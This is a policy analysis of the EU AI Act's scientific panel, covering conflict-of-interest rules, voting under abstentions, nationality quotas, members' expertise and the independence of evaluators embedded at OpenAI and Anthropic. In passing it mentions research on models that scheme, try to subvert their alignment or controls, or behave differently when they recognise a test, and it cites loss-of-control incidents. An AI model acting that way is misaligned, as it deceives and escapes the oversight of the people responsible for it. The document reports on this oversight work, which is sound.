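The form covers many kinds of ties but collects less information about their size. For work and research support, it has spaces for the activity, the dates, the organisation and a description, but not the amount. A €500 fee for a workshop and a €500,000 grant could look much the same unless the applicant chose to give the figure. The investment threshold applies to each company separately, so someone with €9,000 in each of five AI companies could answer no to the investment question while holding €45,000 in the industry. The last question might reveal this, but only if the applicant thought the holdings could seem to undermine his or her independence.

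The family questions have a similar limit. They cover stepchildren and registered partners, but not siblings or an unregistered partner who lives with the applicant, and they cover only what the applicant knows.

Future employment is a more serious gap, particularly for the experts Zenner favours. AI companies want to hire young people who are good at testing advanced models, and a member who hopes for such a job has a reason not to offend a likely employer. Members must report changes to their declarations, including "upcoming activities", which would presumably cover a job they had accepted, but the form has no question about job applications. The European Commission's Implementing Regulation also has no cooling-off period, so a member could advise on a company's model shortly before their term ended and join the company soon after. The duty of confidentiality would limit what the member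 could tell the new employer, but not remove the earlier temptation to be lenient.

### How the Commission deals with a conflict

A declared interest is not necessarily a conflict, so the European Commission's departments review applicants' answers and use the guidance in the second annex to the Commission's call to decide whether any interest is a conflict relevant to the panel's work. The AI Office also checks public information, such as the applicant's publications, so the Commission does not rely entirely on what applicants disclose. If the Commission finds no conflict, the applicant can join the panel without restrictions.

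If it does find a conflict of interest, it can refuse to appoint the applicant or appoint them with restrictions. These may keep the member out of certain meetings or activities, such as drafting opinions, and may require the member to abstain from particular discussions or votes. The guidance leaves the choice to "the specific circumstances" and gives no examples. One official might refuse an applicant who holds €20,000 of shares in a provider, while another might appoint the same person and require them to abstain from tasks about that company.

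The restrictions suit Zenner's argument because the Commission can tailor them to each expert. A specialist in cyberattacks who once worked for a provider could help design the panel's general tests but take no part in drafting an opinion on that provider's model, whereas under ICCL's approach the panel would lose the specialist.

But outsiders cannot easily tell whether the Commission is applying restrictions properly. It must publish members' declarations, although it uses technical measures to keep them out of search results. The European Commission's Implementing Regulation does not include the Commission's assessments of conflicts, or the restrictions it imposes, in the list of documents to be published. A reader may therefore learn that a member has received money from a company, but not whether that member worked on an opinion about the company's model. A short public note with each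 opinion, listing who drafted it and who stood aside, would fix most of this without revealing trade secrets.

### What abstentions cost

Restrictions can also make it harder for the panel to issue an alert, which needs the votes of 31 of the 60 members. Suppose ten members have to abstain because of ties to the company concerned. If they still count toward the total, 31 of the remaining 50 must agree, or 62 percent. If they don't count, 26 votes are enough.

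| Members who must abstain | Votes needed if the total includes them | Votes needed if the total excludes them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 of 60 (52%) | 31 of 60 (52%) |
| 10 | 31 of 50 (62%) | 26 of 50 (52%) |
| 20 | 31 of 40 (78%) | 21 of 40 (53%) |
| 29 | 31 of 31 (100%) | 16 of 31 (52%) |
| 30 | Impossible | 16 of 30 (53%) |

The wording of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation favours the middle column, because it refers to a majority of "the members" and not of those who vote. The panel's rules of procedure should settle the point, since they must cover voting and the Commission must publish them. However, the Commission's page on the panel, updated on 5 November 2026, links to members' biographies and declarations but doesn't mention any rules of procedure, so it is still unclear how abstentions count. The rules could in principle define "the members" as those entitled to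 vote on the matter, but a provider challenging an alert backed by only 26 votes would have an obvious argument that this is not a majority of the members.

The voting rules may also provide for a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless members object by a deadline. Silence normally counts as agreement, so the rules need to make an exception for members whom the Commission has told to abstain. Otherwise, their abstentions will count as support.

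Under the stricter count, abstention has the opposite effect because it works exactly like a vote against the alert. If ten members might be too lenient toward a company that has paid them, making them abstain does not help the alert pass, since at worst they would have voted no. It even blocks yes votes from any who would have put their ties aside. Abstention does help when members with ties to a competitor might vote for an unjustified alert. It also makes the panel look more impartial, which may matter in court.

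Abstentions can decide whether an alert passes. If all 60 members vote and 60 percent support the alert, it passes with 36 votes. If ten abstain and 60 percent of the other 50 support it, it gets 30 votes, one short of the 31 it needs.

Several companies may be involved at once, as in the autumn's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. If ten members had ties to one company and another ten to the other, an alert covering models from both would need 31 of the remaining 40 votes. Abstentions matter less for requests for information, because the rapporteur needs authorisation from only a third of the members. With ten abstentions, that is still 20 of the remaining 50, or 40 percent.

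The Commission can limit this drawback by ordering abstentions only for substantial ties, and by letting members with weaker ties vote but not draft. It can also refuse applicants who would have to abstain often, because a member who cannot vote on the largest providers takes up one of 60 seats and makes every alert about those providers harder to pass.

### Impartiality in a panel of 60 and a team of three

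Zenner says that industry contacts need not be a problem if the panel has "a decent number" of experts without them and is "impartial as a group". He does not say how many would be enough, and the European Commission's Implementing Regulation sets numbers for nationality but none for experts without industry ties. The Regulation also requires each expert to be independent of providers, so the Commission cannot admit a provider's employee on the ground that 59 others will balance that person out. It can rely on the impartiality of the group only for ties that this requirement allows.

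A group could be impartial in two ways. Its members' ties could offset one another, with some experts close to OpenAI and others close to Google, or members without ties could outnumber the rest. Offsetting ties may work in a dispute about one company's model. They fail when the companies want the same thing, such as less demanding evaluations or a narrower definition of systemic risk, because ten experts with ties to ten different companies might then all lean the same way.

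Outnumbering biased members works better, but how well depends on how clear the case is. Suppose that an alert is justified and that each unbiased member, deciding independently, has a 60 percent chance of supporting it. If all 60 members are unbiased, the alert gets the necessary 31 votes more than 90 percent of the time. If ten of the 60 always vote no, it passes only about 45 percent of the time. When the evidence is stronger and each unbiased member has a 75 percent chance of voting yes, it passes about 99 percent of the time, even with those ten voting no. These figures are only illustrative, because real members talk to each other and read the same documents, so their votes are not independent. Still, 50 unbiased members can easily outvote ten biased ones when the danger is obvious, but may well fail to when it is doubtful, which is when the panel's judgement matters most.

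Most of the panel's work does not need such a vote. Under the European Commission's Implementing Regulation, a set share of the members must support alerts, requests for information, the rules of procedure and the recommendation of a Chair and vice-chair. Advice about evaluation methods and help for a national authority do not require a vote of all the members, although the rules of procedure could add one. A team of three may do this work more or less alone.

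Teams are so small that having an impartial panel overall offers little protection against conflicts of interest. If ten of the 60 members had a relevant tie, such as a recent payment from the provider, and the Commission drew teams of three at random, 43 percent of teams would include at least one of them and 7 percent would have a majority with ties. But the Commission looks for specialists, who probably have more ties than average. If 12 members specialised in a subject and six of them had ties to the provider, 91 percent of teams drawn at random from the 12 would include someone with a tie, and half would have a majority with ties.

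The Commission can avoid this by choosing from the six specialists without ties, if enough of them are available. It can also let specialists with ties join the discussions but not the drafting. Having no ties matters most for the rapporteur. A contributor with a modest, declared tie does less harm, because two colleagues see the same evidence and can object.

Conflicts of interest need separate treatment when members start alerts on their own initiative. Under the Implementing Regulation, the Commission must consider possible conflicts when it appoints people to a task, but nobody appoints members who decide to prepare an alert. A member with a grant from one company could begin work on an alert about its main competitor unless an earlier restriction or the rules of procedure prevented it. Requiring members who prepare an alert to attach their declarations to the draft would at least let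 the other members see such a grant before they voted.

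## The case for breadth, and what the 2026 appointments favoured

Some organisations cared more about the range of people on the panel than about members' ties or technical skill. Equality bodies and several civil society groups wanted people who know the sectors that use AI, and the rights it can infringe, to help oversee it. The member states wanted seats for their own nationals. The Implementing Regulation gave both groups much of what they wanted. The Commission then followed the nationality rules almost exactly, but left the wording on sectors and rights out of its call for applicants.

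### What knowledge of sectors and rights would add

Equinet and ENNHRI are European networks that represent more than 60 national equality bodies and human rights institutions. In *Ensuring strong equality and fundamental rights safeguards in the political agreement* (2023), they warned that the AI Office would have to police the makers of powerful "foundation models", roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose models, without specific expertise in enforcing equality and human rights law. They wanted the Act to explicitly require such expertise in the oversight of these models, and complained that the plans did not require it of independent testers either.

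Equality bodies handle complaints and take cases to court, so their staff know how discrimination happens in everyday life. Suppose a company uses a general-purpose model to screen job applicants, and the model marks people down for gaps in their employment. An evaluator who checks whether the model treats men and women with identical CVs alike would find nothing wrong. A discrimination lawyer would also ask whether most of the applicants with gaps are women who stopped work to raise children, in which case the model may be discriminating indirectly.

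Biology offers a similar example, which Zenner would probably accept. Any model evaluator can count how many questions about growing a virus a model answers correctly, but it takes a virologist to know which step amateurs usually fail at and whether the model's answer would get them past it.

The actuaries' association AAE thought the draft rules focused too much on general-purpose models, given that the panel must also support national market surveillance. It supported the Commission's wider wording on expertise, while noting that this wording went beyond the Act. The Act still requires expertise in AI, and an implementing regulation cannot waive a condition in the law it implements. The Commission can therefore prefer an AI expert who also knows hospitals, but it could hardly appoint a hospital manager who knows nothing about AI.

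ICCL, which wanted a strict rule on conflicts, also called the inclusion of fundamental rights and equality "commendable". Adding experts in these fields would probably also reduce the share of panel members with industry ties, because a discrimination lawyer does not need computing time from an AI company.

AlgorithmWatch, a civil society organisation that studies automated decisions, worries more generally that ideas such as superintelligence get far too much attention in debates about governing AI, although it takes long-term risks seriously. It was not writing about the panel, and its complaint applies less to the panel's work on loss of control, which now concerns actual incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. The complaint is stronger as a warning about who gets left out when most seats go to people who study the most advanced models.

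This knowledge can come from outside the panel too. Equinet and ENNHRI also wanted the AI Office to have a duty to notify national equality and rights bodies and cooperate with them. The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC) has written to the Irish government in support of changes that would make market surveillance authorities use rights expertise properly in enforcement. An institution with investigators and years of case files can offer more than a single lawyer serving in a personal capacity, but it cannot vote on an alert or see the information available to a rapporteur.

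### The eight areas in the call

Under recital 2 of the Implementing Regulation, the criteria in the call should ensure that the Commission selects people with knowledge of applied sectors, fundamental rights and equality. The European Commission's call takes a sentence from Article 3 but omits its phrase about these areas. The sentence still ends with "as appropriate", which now has little to qualify, so it looks as if someone copied the sentence and cut the phrase out. Article 3 binds the Commission whatever the call says, but people decide whether to apply by reading the call.

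The table gives the sectors, rights and social questions that the call mentions under each of its eight areas of expertise.

| Area | Sectors, rights and social questions mentioned |
|---|---|
| Evaluating models' capabilities, tendencies and impacts | Fundamental rights assessments; economic impact |
| Methods of risk assessment | None |
| Technical measures that reduce risk | None |
| Misuse and deployment | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; manipulation; discrimination; public health, safety and security; fundamental rights; society |
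| Use of models for cyberattacks | Critical infrastructure; social engineering (tricking people into giving access) |
| The provider's own security | None |
| Risks that emerge from a model's own behaviour | None |
| Measuring computing power | None |

Most of the sector knowledge falls under the call's area on misuse and deployment, which includes "domain expertise in (the intersection of GPAI with)" the listed risks, where GPAI means general-purpose AI. The brackets leave it unclear whether a biologist needed to have worked on AI, but candidates separately needed a proven scientific impact on AI research or the study of AI's effects. A leading authority on anthrax who had never published on AI would therefore probably have failed.

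The sectors that remain in the call are mainly those where a model could contribute to a disaster. The call treats health as a matter of public safety and does not mention hospitals using models to sort patients. Nor does it name education, employment, credit, policing or migration, although all five are on the Act's list of high-risk uses and national authorities will bring cases about them.

### Generalists and two kinds of specialist

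Zenner's complaint about generalists, people who follow AI as a whole without researching any particular part of it, does not apply to sector experts. A virologist who studies whether models help people make pathogens is as much a specialist as someone who tests models for deception. A panel of such specialists could cover a broad range of subjects even if each member had a narrow specialty.

The Future of Life Institute proposed something close to this. It wanted Article 3 to name five groups of expertise:

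- machine learning, including how developers train models;
- evaluating and testing models;
- safety engineering and the assessment of systemic risk;
- cybersecurity and privacy;
- applied sectors, fundamental rights, equality, ethics and social science.

It called for "proportionate representation" of these fields, with enough technical depth to evaluate advanced models. If that means equal shares, each group would get 12 of the 60 seats. Sectors, rights, ethics and all of social science would share 12 seats, and technical subjects would get the other 48.

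A panel of sixty cannot have depth in every field the Act touches, even though members can cover more than one subject. Dividing the seats evenly among the call's eight areas gives each seven or eight members. Also covering the eight headings in the Act's list of high-risk uses would leave fewer than four members per subject. A team normally has three members, so the Commission would lack a full team of specialists in a subject if one member had a conflict of interest and another was on a long research trip.

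In 2024, the ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee wanted the Commission to set out the panel's work in more detail before fixing the number of experts, because the number needed depends on how many subjects the panel must cover. The Commission kept the limit of 60, although recital 3 of the Implementing Regulation commits it to evaluating that limit in the light of experience.

Generalists also have a use that Zenner does not consider. At least 31 members must vote for an alert, and most members will be unfamiliar with any one subject. An expert in measuring computing power, for example, is a well-educated layperson on biological weapons. Someone used to judging arguments from several fields may be better at spotting a weak step in the team's reasoning. This is a reason to have some generalists among the voters, but a much weaker reason to appoint one as rapporteur.

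The Future of Life Institute had a more useful idea for teams, which was that the Secretariat should choose contributors whose expertise complements the rapporteur's. A task about a model that gives medical advice might then go to a model evaluator, a physician and a specialist in patients' rights. The Commission did not include this in Article 7, and the closest the final text comes is a mention of "sectoral expertise" in recital 6.

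### Seats by nationality

The Implementing Regulation needed the member states' approval, and according to Zenner they used this leverage to press the Commission for national quotas. He does not report their reasons. One might be legitimacy, since a government will find it easier to accept a finding from a panel that includes one of its nationals. Another might be local knowledge. A model could refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Latvian, and a panel without a Latvian speaker might never check.

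Each country with a qualified applicant gets one to three seats. This rule covers the 27 EU member states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which take part in the EU's single market through the European Economic Area (EEA). One seat for each of these 30 countries fills 30 of the 60 seats. Their nationals must also hold at least four-fifths of the seats, or 48, so another 18 are reserved for them. That leaves at most 12 for the rest of the world. Switzerland is outside the EEA, so its one member takes one of those 12, although Zenner counted the country on the European side.

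As the Future of Life Institute pointed out, these numbers give the Europeans a decisive majority. An alert needs 31 votes, so the twelve non-European members cannot pass one alone, nor can they block one that the other 48 support.

Under Article 3(4) of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation, the minimum and maximum number of members from each country apply only if the Commission can still cover the relevant areas of expertise well enough. If the only three specialists in a narrow subject were German, and Germany already had three members, the Commission could exceed the limit. Recital 4 sets the limit of three "in any event", without this exception. The article prevails, as it does on the appointment of teams. The mismatch suggests that the exception was added late, perhaps in response to comments like those of the ACM committee, which had asked for scarce expertise to take precedence.

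Zenner wanted the Commission to use the exception. He doubted that every small country had someone fully prepared for the work, and he warned the Commission not to trust member states' recommendations blindly. The call let applicants attach a statement from a national public authority vouching for their expertise, so governments could recommend people.

The European Commission's list of members gives each person's nationality.

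| Countries | Members from each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain, Sweden | 3 | 21 |
| Austria, Czechia, Finland, Lithuania, Netherlands, Romania | 2 | 12 |
| Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Denmark, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, Malta, Norway, Portugal, Slovakia, Slovenia | 1 | 16 |
| Canada, United Kingdom, United States | 2 | 6 |
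| Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland, Ukraine | 1 | 5 |

Nationals of EU and EEA countries hold 49 seats, one more than the minimum, and 11 members come from elsewhere. All 27 member states have someone on the panel. Liechtenstein does not, either because it had no qualified applicant or because the Commission used the exception. No country has more than three members, so the Commission did not use the exception to exceed the limit.

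The panel probably lost less expertise to the guarantee of one seat per country than Zenner feared. The guarantee can have decided at most 16 seats, those of the countries with exactly one member, because the Commission had no duty to appoint a second. Some of those 16 people would surely have been appointed anyway. One of them is the Chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the only Irish member.

The other two limits may have mattered more. The Commission filled 11 of the 12 seats open to the rest of the world, which suggests strong demand for them. Seven countries reached the maximum of three, including the five most populous member states. The Commission may have passed over a fourth German or French applicant in favour of someone less qualified, but the list does not show whether it did.

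### Nationality and where members work

If the quotas are meant to bring in knowledge of different countries, nationality is a rough guide to it. Announcements by employers and research networks give the workplaces of 14 members. ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers, named ten. The University of Cambridge named two more of its staff, and the University of Hamburg (2026) and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS, 2026), an American nonprofit, named one each. This sample favours institutions that publicise appointments.

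Eleven of the 14 hold EU nationality, but five of those 11 work for British or American institutions. Alessandro Abate, for example, counts as Italian but works at Oxford, and Mantas Mazeika counts as Lithuanian but works for CAIS. The three members from outside the EEA, who are Egyptian, Ukrainian and Chinese, all work at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany. They might give a market surveillance authority in Stuttgart more local knowledge than a researcher who left Italy years ago would give one in Rome.

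The quotas are also a poor measure of whether members think alike. Three current and two former members of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence sit on the panel. They are Irish, Italian, Spanish, Austrian and Finnish, so they look geographically balanced despite having worked at the same place. The field is small, and people who study the risks of advanced AI tend to know one another. Colleagues can disagree, but five members with a shared background are less likely to catch one another's blind spots than five who trained in different places.

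### The gender rule

The Commission must ensure gender balance "to the extent possible". When choosing between two equally qualified candidates, it must prefer the one from the underrepresented gender. The rule sets no quota and does not help a candidate who is even slightly less qualified.

How often the tie-break applies depends on how finely the Commission grades applicants, and the call gives no grading scale. Exact ties will be rare if the Commission scores applicants out of 100, but common if it sorts them into strong, adequate and weak, in which case the rule could decide many seats. The nationality rules also limit the tie-break's effect, because for some seats the Commission is choosing among a handful of people from one country.

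Judging by first names, which is an imperfect method, about 25 of the 60 members are women. That number would be remarkable if women made up a fifth of the qualified applicants, but not if they made up two-fifths.

### What the members know

The European Commission says the members' expertise covers areas matching the eight in the call, but its list does not identify which areas each member covers. It says members outside academia work in organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society. Of the 14 known workplaces, 13 are universities or research institutes and one is a nonprofit.

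The next table counts members by the subject they were best known for before their appointment. It excludes AI research and AI policy. It also leaves out anyone whose main subject is unclear, so the numbers are minimums.

| Main subject | Members | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Céline Castets-Renard, Michèle Finck, Maarten Herbosch | 3 |
| Biological risk | Cassidy Nelson, Jassi Pannu | 2 |
| Health technology | Matthias Samwald, Katarzyna Wac | 2 |
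| Cybersecurity | Vincent Lenders, Haralambos Mouratidis | 2 |
| Ethics of technology | Judith Simon | 1 |
| Economics | Jakub Growiec | 1 |
| Online misinformation | Walter Quattrociocchi | 1 |
| Technology in education | Janika Leoste | 1 |

At least 13 members therefore come from outside the main field. Without the two cybersecurity specialists there are 11, close to the 12 seats that equal shares would have given to sectors, rights and social science under the Future of Life Institute's proposal. Zenner's side did well too. The ten ELLIS researchers alone make up a sixth of the panel, and other members, such as Marius Hobbhahn and Adam Gleave, are known for testing advanced models or making them safer. (Whether such people's employers are too close to AI companies is a separate matter.)

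The breadth is uneven, though. The table includes specialists in law and biological risk, as one would expect from the call. Of the sectors where national authorities will supervise everyday uses of AI, it covers only health and education, with three people in total. Nobody in it is known mainly for work on policing, migration, banking or employment. Some of the other 47 members may know these fields well, and a good lawyer can learn how a border agency works. But an authority that asked the panel for help with a credit-scoring system might get three experts who first had to study credit scoring.

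The panel's early work has not tested this weakness. On 23 November 2026 the members discussed their first projects, in five areas: evaluations; cyber risk; harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and loss of control. The European Commission's account of the meeting mentions no request from a national authority. So far, general-purpose models have crowded out the panel's other duties, as the actuaries feared, though the panel is only six months old and the AI Office needed this help first.

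Even in these five areas, there are few specialists. The table lists two in biological risk, one fewer than a team needs, and neither is a national of an EEA country, which may complicate their access to classified information. It lists no obvious specialist in chemical or nuclear risks.

The Advisory Forum could fill some of the gaps with general advice. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Forum met on 16 November and elected one co-chair from civil society and one from business. The panel's Chair and vice-chair joined one session. If the two bodies meet regularly, the panel could at least learn whom to invite to a hearing.

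### The people who applied

Zenner wrote in October 2025 that the call had attracted "hundreds of applicants". The University of Hamburg later put the number at more than 1,000 when it announced Judith Simon's appointment. The Commission may have given appointees a figure that Zenner did not have. If the higher number is right, fewer than 6 percent of applicants got a seat.

Neither figure comes with a breakdown by field, country or gender. The Implementing Regulation does not require the Commission to publish anything about the applicants it turned down or how it scored anyone. Without that information, it is hard to say what the Commission favoured, because the list of appointees reflects both who applied and whom the Commission chose.

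Suppose the three lawyers in the table are the only ones on the panel. If 50 of 1,000 applicants were lawyers, 6 percent of them were selected, the same rate as for everyone else. The panel would then have few lawyers because few applied, probably because of how the call was worded. If 200 were lawyers, only 1.5 percent of them were selected, against about 7 percent of the others, and the Commission must have preferred other kinds of expertise. When the members' terms end in 2028, the remedy would be to change the call in the first case and the scoring in the second.

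The reserve list would help to tell these cases apart by showing how many qualified lawyers were not appointed, but the Commission does not have to publish it either.

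## Whether an employer's work for AI companies compromises an expert

Some of the people who know most about advanced models work for external evaluators. AI companies do not employ them, but they need those companies' permission to test unreleased models, and since October 2026 some have worked in the companies' offices. ICCL's reasoning would probably exclude them from the panel, while Zenner particularly wanted them on it. The Implementing Regulation does not settle the dispute, because it restricts an expert's own contracts with providers but does not mention contracts held by the expert's employer.

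### What Article 10(2) prohibits

Article 10(2) of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation sets a general duty for experts to be independent of every provider. This duty requires that, during their term, they be neither employed by a provider nor in a contractual relationship with one, "which could affect" their independence, impartiality and objectivity. The call has the same ban without the "could affect" qualifier.

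On the plain wording, only the expert's own position counts. When OpenAI signs an agreement with a testing organisation, the contract is between the two organisations. The testing organisation's scientists have no contract with OpenAI, and neither does its chief executive, who signs on the organisation's behalf.

The narrow reading is probably right, which leaves an employer's contract to the declaration of interests and any restrictions that follow from it. A stricter reading is possible because the words "requiring that" may introduce a minimum rather than a full definition. An expert whose employer got most of its income from one provider could then fail the general duty without having a personal contract. Recital 8 gives this reading some support, since it presents independence as a way to avoid conflicts of interest, and an employer's contract can create a conflict too. But the Commission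 dropped the draft's ban on all "financial or other interests" in a provider, and it would be strange to do that if the narrower replacement still implied the same ban.

The qualifier "could affect" raises a separate problem for universities. Under the Act, any body that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name can be a provider, even if it charges nothing. A university hospital that builds a tool for sorting emergency patients and uses it on them would probably be a provider. The Act's exemption for AI made solely for scientific research does not cover a tool in use on patients. If "could affect" applies only to contracts, everyone on that university's payroll works for a provider and cannot sit on the panel, even if their work has nothing to do with the tool. Since most members work in academia, this reading could disqualify a large part of the panel. The sensible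 solution is to apply "could affect" to jobs as well, and to ask whether the job gives the expert a reason to favour anyone.

The call offers no such solution because its ban has no qualifier, but this stricter wording matters mainly at admission. The European Commission may dismiss a member under Article 4 of its Implementing Regulation if the member no longer meets the conditions in Article 10, which include the qualifier. A harmless contract could therefore have kept an applicant out in September 2025, even though a member who signed the same contract a year later could stay on the panel.

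The table applies both texts to four common situations. The entries are interpretations, since neither text deals with these cases expressly.

| Expert's situation | Article 10(2), if only the expert's own ties count | Article 10(2), if the employer's ties count too | The call, read literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works for an evaluator that has an agreement with a provider | Allowed | Barred if the agreement could affect independence | Allowed |
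| Works for such an evaluator and has personally signed confidentiality terms with the provider | Barred if the terms could affect independence | Barred if the terms or the agreement could affect independence | Barred |
| Works at a university with a grant from a provider | Allowed | Barred if the grant could affect independence | Allowed |
| Works at a university that puts its own AI tool into service | Barred, unless "could affect" applies to jobs | Barred, unless "could affect" applies to jobs | Barred |

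The second row could cover some people unintentionally. A company that lets outsiders see its internal systems will usually want each of them to sign an agreement. A member who worked inside a provider as part of an evaluator's team might therefore have a personal contract with that provider. A colleague who managed the team from outside would not, although the manager may have more to lose if the evaluator's relationship with the provider ends.

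An evaluator that sells an AI system for monitoring other AI systems is also a provider under the Act, so the Commission must again decide whether "could affect" applies to its employees' jobs.

### An evaluator's chief executive on the panel

The European Commission's list of members does not name their employers, but Apollo Research's website shows that one German member, Marius Hobbhahn, is its chief executive. Apollo studies whether AI models scheme, meaning they secretly pursue aims their developers did not intend.

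Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (16 November 2026) that six of its staff would work within OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. They will examine whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice.

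Apollo's joint research with OpenAI included a stress test of OpenAI's anti-scheming training, which they published in September 2025, the month applications to the panel closed. The Commission appointed Hobbhahn the following June. It therefore does not seem to automatically bar experts whose employers work with providers, which fits the narrow reading of Article 10(2). However, it may have attached unpublished restrictions to his appointment.

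The November pilot came after the appointment, and an employer's new agreement with a large provider appears to be a change that members must declare under Article 10(4) of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation. The Commission last updated its page on the panel on 5 November, eleven days before Apollo's announcement, so checking how members have declared the autumn's agreements will require a later version of the page.

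None of this is evidence that Hobbhahn would judge OpenAI leniently. His position is a useful test of the rules because it combines the two things that ICCL and Zenner disagree about. He leads an organisation with rare knowledge of loss of control. The panel has already contributed questions on that subject to the AI Office's inquiries, and one of the companies that received them has given his staff access to its models.

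### What the companies and evaluators have agreed

Anthropic made the first of the autumn's agreements. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors, but outsiders can see that information and publish conclusions about it. The company also works with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

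OpenAI followed a month later. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI had used outside testers since GPT-4 (*Strengthening safety with external testing*), but mostly to test early versions of a model before its release. The new arrangements also let evaluators look at how the company trains and monitors its models.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
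|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Anthropic's risk assessments and safety practices | Attempts by models to subvert alignment or control | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | Apollo publishes reports and can explain the limits of its work | Transluce reports to the company and the public |
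| Company's control over reports | Can require some redactions | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

METR's terms on pay are the clearest. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens (free use of their models). A METR employee on the panel would still have to declare this, because free use of an expensive model counts as non-monetary support.

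Anthropic cannot block METR from publishing its conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can still limit what METR discloses. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplies the six METR employees with equipment and workspace and can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

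METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first major report after the announcement, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still freely share its main conclusions, and it could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

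Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR reported that, apart from cases it noted in the text, the companies had not redacted anything important to its conclusions.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described OpenAI's programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it fell short of Altman's pledge, but called the partners credible and the investigations valuable.

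The limits have a mixed effect for the panel. An evaluator with six weeks and a narrow remit has less to lose from offending the company than one with a permanent place inside it, but it also learns less that it can bring to the panel. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for deep access. It says that tests of a finished model come too late, because a model may do harm inside the company long before release. It adds that much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, and that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. If Apollo is right, the people who know most about loss of control will increasingly be those who have worked inside a provider.

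### Why unpaid access can still influence an evaluator

METR, the evaluator most often discussed, takes no money for its work for AI companies, so critics have focused on access and personal relationships. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The article quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI companies' employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the standards for financial auditors.

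A company can revoke an evaluator's access without giving a reason, and an evaluator that loses access also loses much of what makes its work valuable. METR, for example, lists its assessments of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5, among others, as done in partnership with the companies, and its assessments of several models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen as done without company involvement. METR could run the Chinese models without permission because their developers had released the weights, but it needs the company's agreement to test an unreleased model.

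But METR has also disclosed that Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from its report, a disclosure one would not expect from an organisation afraid to embarrass its host. Anthropic would also have something to lose by expelling an evaluator it had publicly promised to admit. The evaluator and the company therefore depend on each other, and the evaluator's dependence is probably weaker if it is well known than if it is small and seeking its first agreement.

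The industry's own rules don't deal with conflicts of interest well. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has a standard for independent evaluations called AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) compared it with the conflict rules of medicine and scientific journals and found several gaps. The AEF-1 checklist has a question about whether staff work for the provider or a direct competitor while evaluating the provider, but none about recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. METR could correctly answer "No" to that question even though one evaluator on the October assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job.

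The panel's declaration form covers the past five years, a year more than the 48 months that *PNAS*, an American scientific journal, requires its authors to disclose. But the panel's rules are little better on future jobs, because a member in talks about a job, like that evaluator, could reasonably decide that there was nothing to declare yet.

Bak-Coleman also raises the issue of ties to competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not rule out the assessment because of it. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. An expert with ties to a company whose product competes with one under discussion may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations concerned. The Commission could impose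 the same restriction on a panel member, which would address the complaint a provider is most likely to bring to court.

### Conflicts that come from the work itself

Evaluators on the panel face three further difficulties, and Article 10(2) addresses none of them.

One conflict arises when an expert reviews a colleague's work. Under the Act's code of practice, providers can use external evaluations to show that they have assessed their models' risks properly. If a provider submits a report by Apollo, and the AI Office asks the panel whether the assessment was good enough, a member from Apollo would be assessing their own organisation's work. Auditors call this a self-review threat, and it exists even if the evaluator has never accepted payment. It is easy to prevent, because the Commission knows who wrote the report before it chooses the team.

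Divided duties are harder to deal with. Someone who has worked inside a provider may know something important that a confidentiality agreement forbids them to repeat. If the panel then discusses whether to send an alert about that provider, the member can either break the agreement or withhold a relevant fact from their colleagues. Abstaining avoids the choice but leaves the others no better informed. A formal request to the provider works better here than any rule about conflicts, because a member who knows a document exists might be able to suggest the right question without revealing its contents, though even that could breach some agreements.

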